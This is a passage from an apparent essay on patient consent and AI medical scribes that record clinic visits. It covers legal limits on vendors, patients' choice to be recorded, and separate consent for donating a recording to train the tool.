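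### What the patient still has to decide

Firm limits on what vendors can do with data make patients less reliant on consent for protection. If the law already forbids selling recordings, a patient doesn't have to find and refuse a clause that allows it, and one who signs without reading is nearly as safe as one who studies every word. The patient is then agreeing only to the uses of her data that the note requires.

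The patient still has to decide whether she wants a machine to record her. Some patients would speak less freely with a microphone in the room, even if it were connected only to a computer under the desk. Others object to AI on principle or don't trust the clinic's own staff. In places such as California, the doctor also needs permission to record a confidential conversation, no matter how well she protects the recording.

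Exceptions to these limits also depend on consent. A clinic that normally forbids vendors to train on its data could ask a patient, separately and after her treatment, whether she would donate the recording of one visit to improve the tool. It would have to tell her who would receive the recording and how it would be used, and warn her that she may not be able to undo this. This would be far easier for one recording than for every visit that passes through the chain of vendors.
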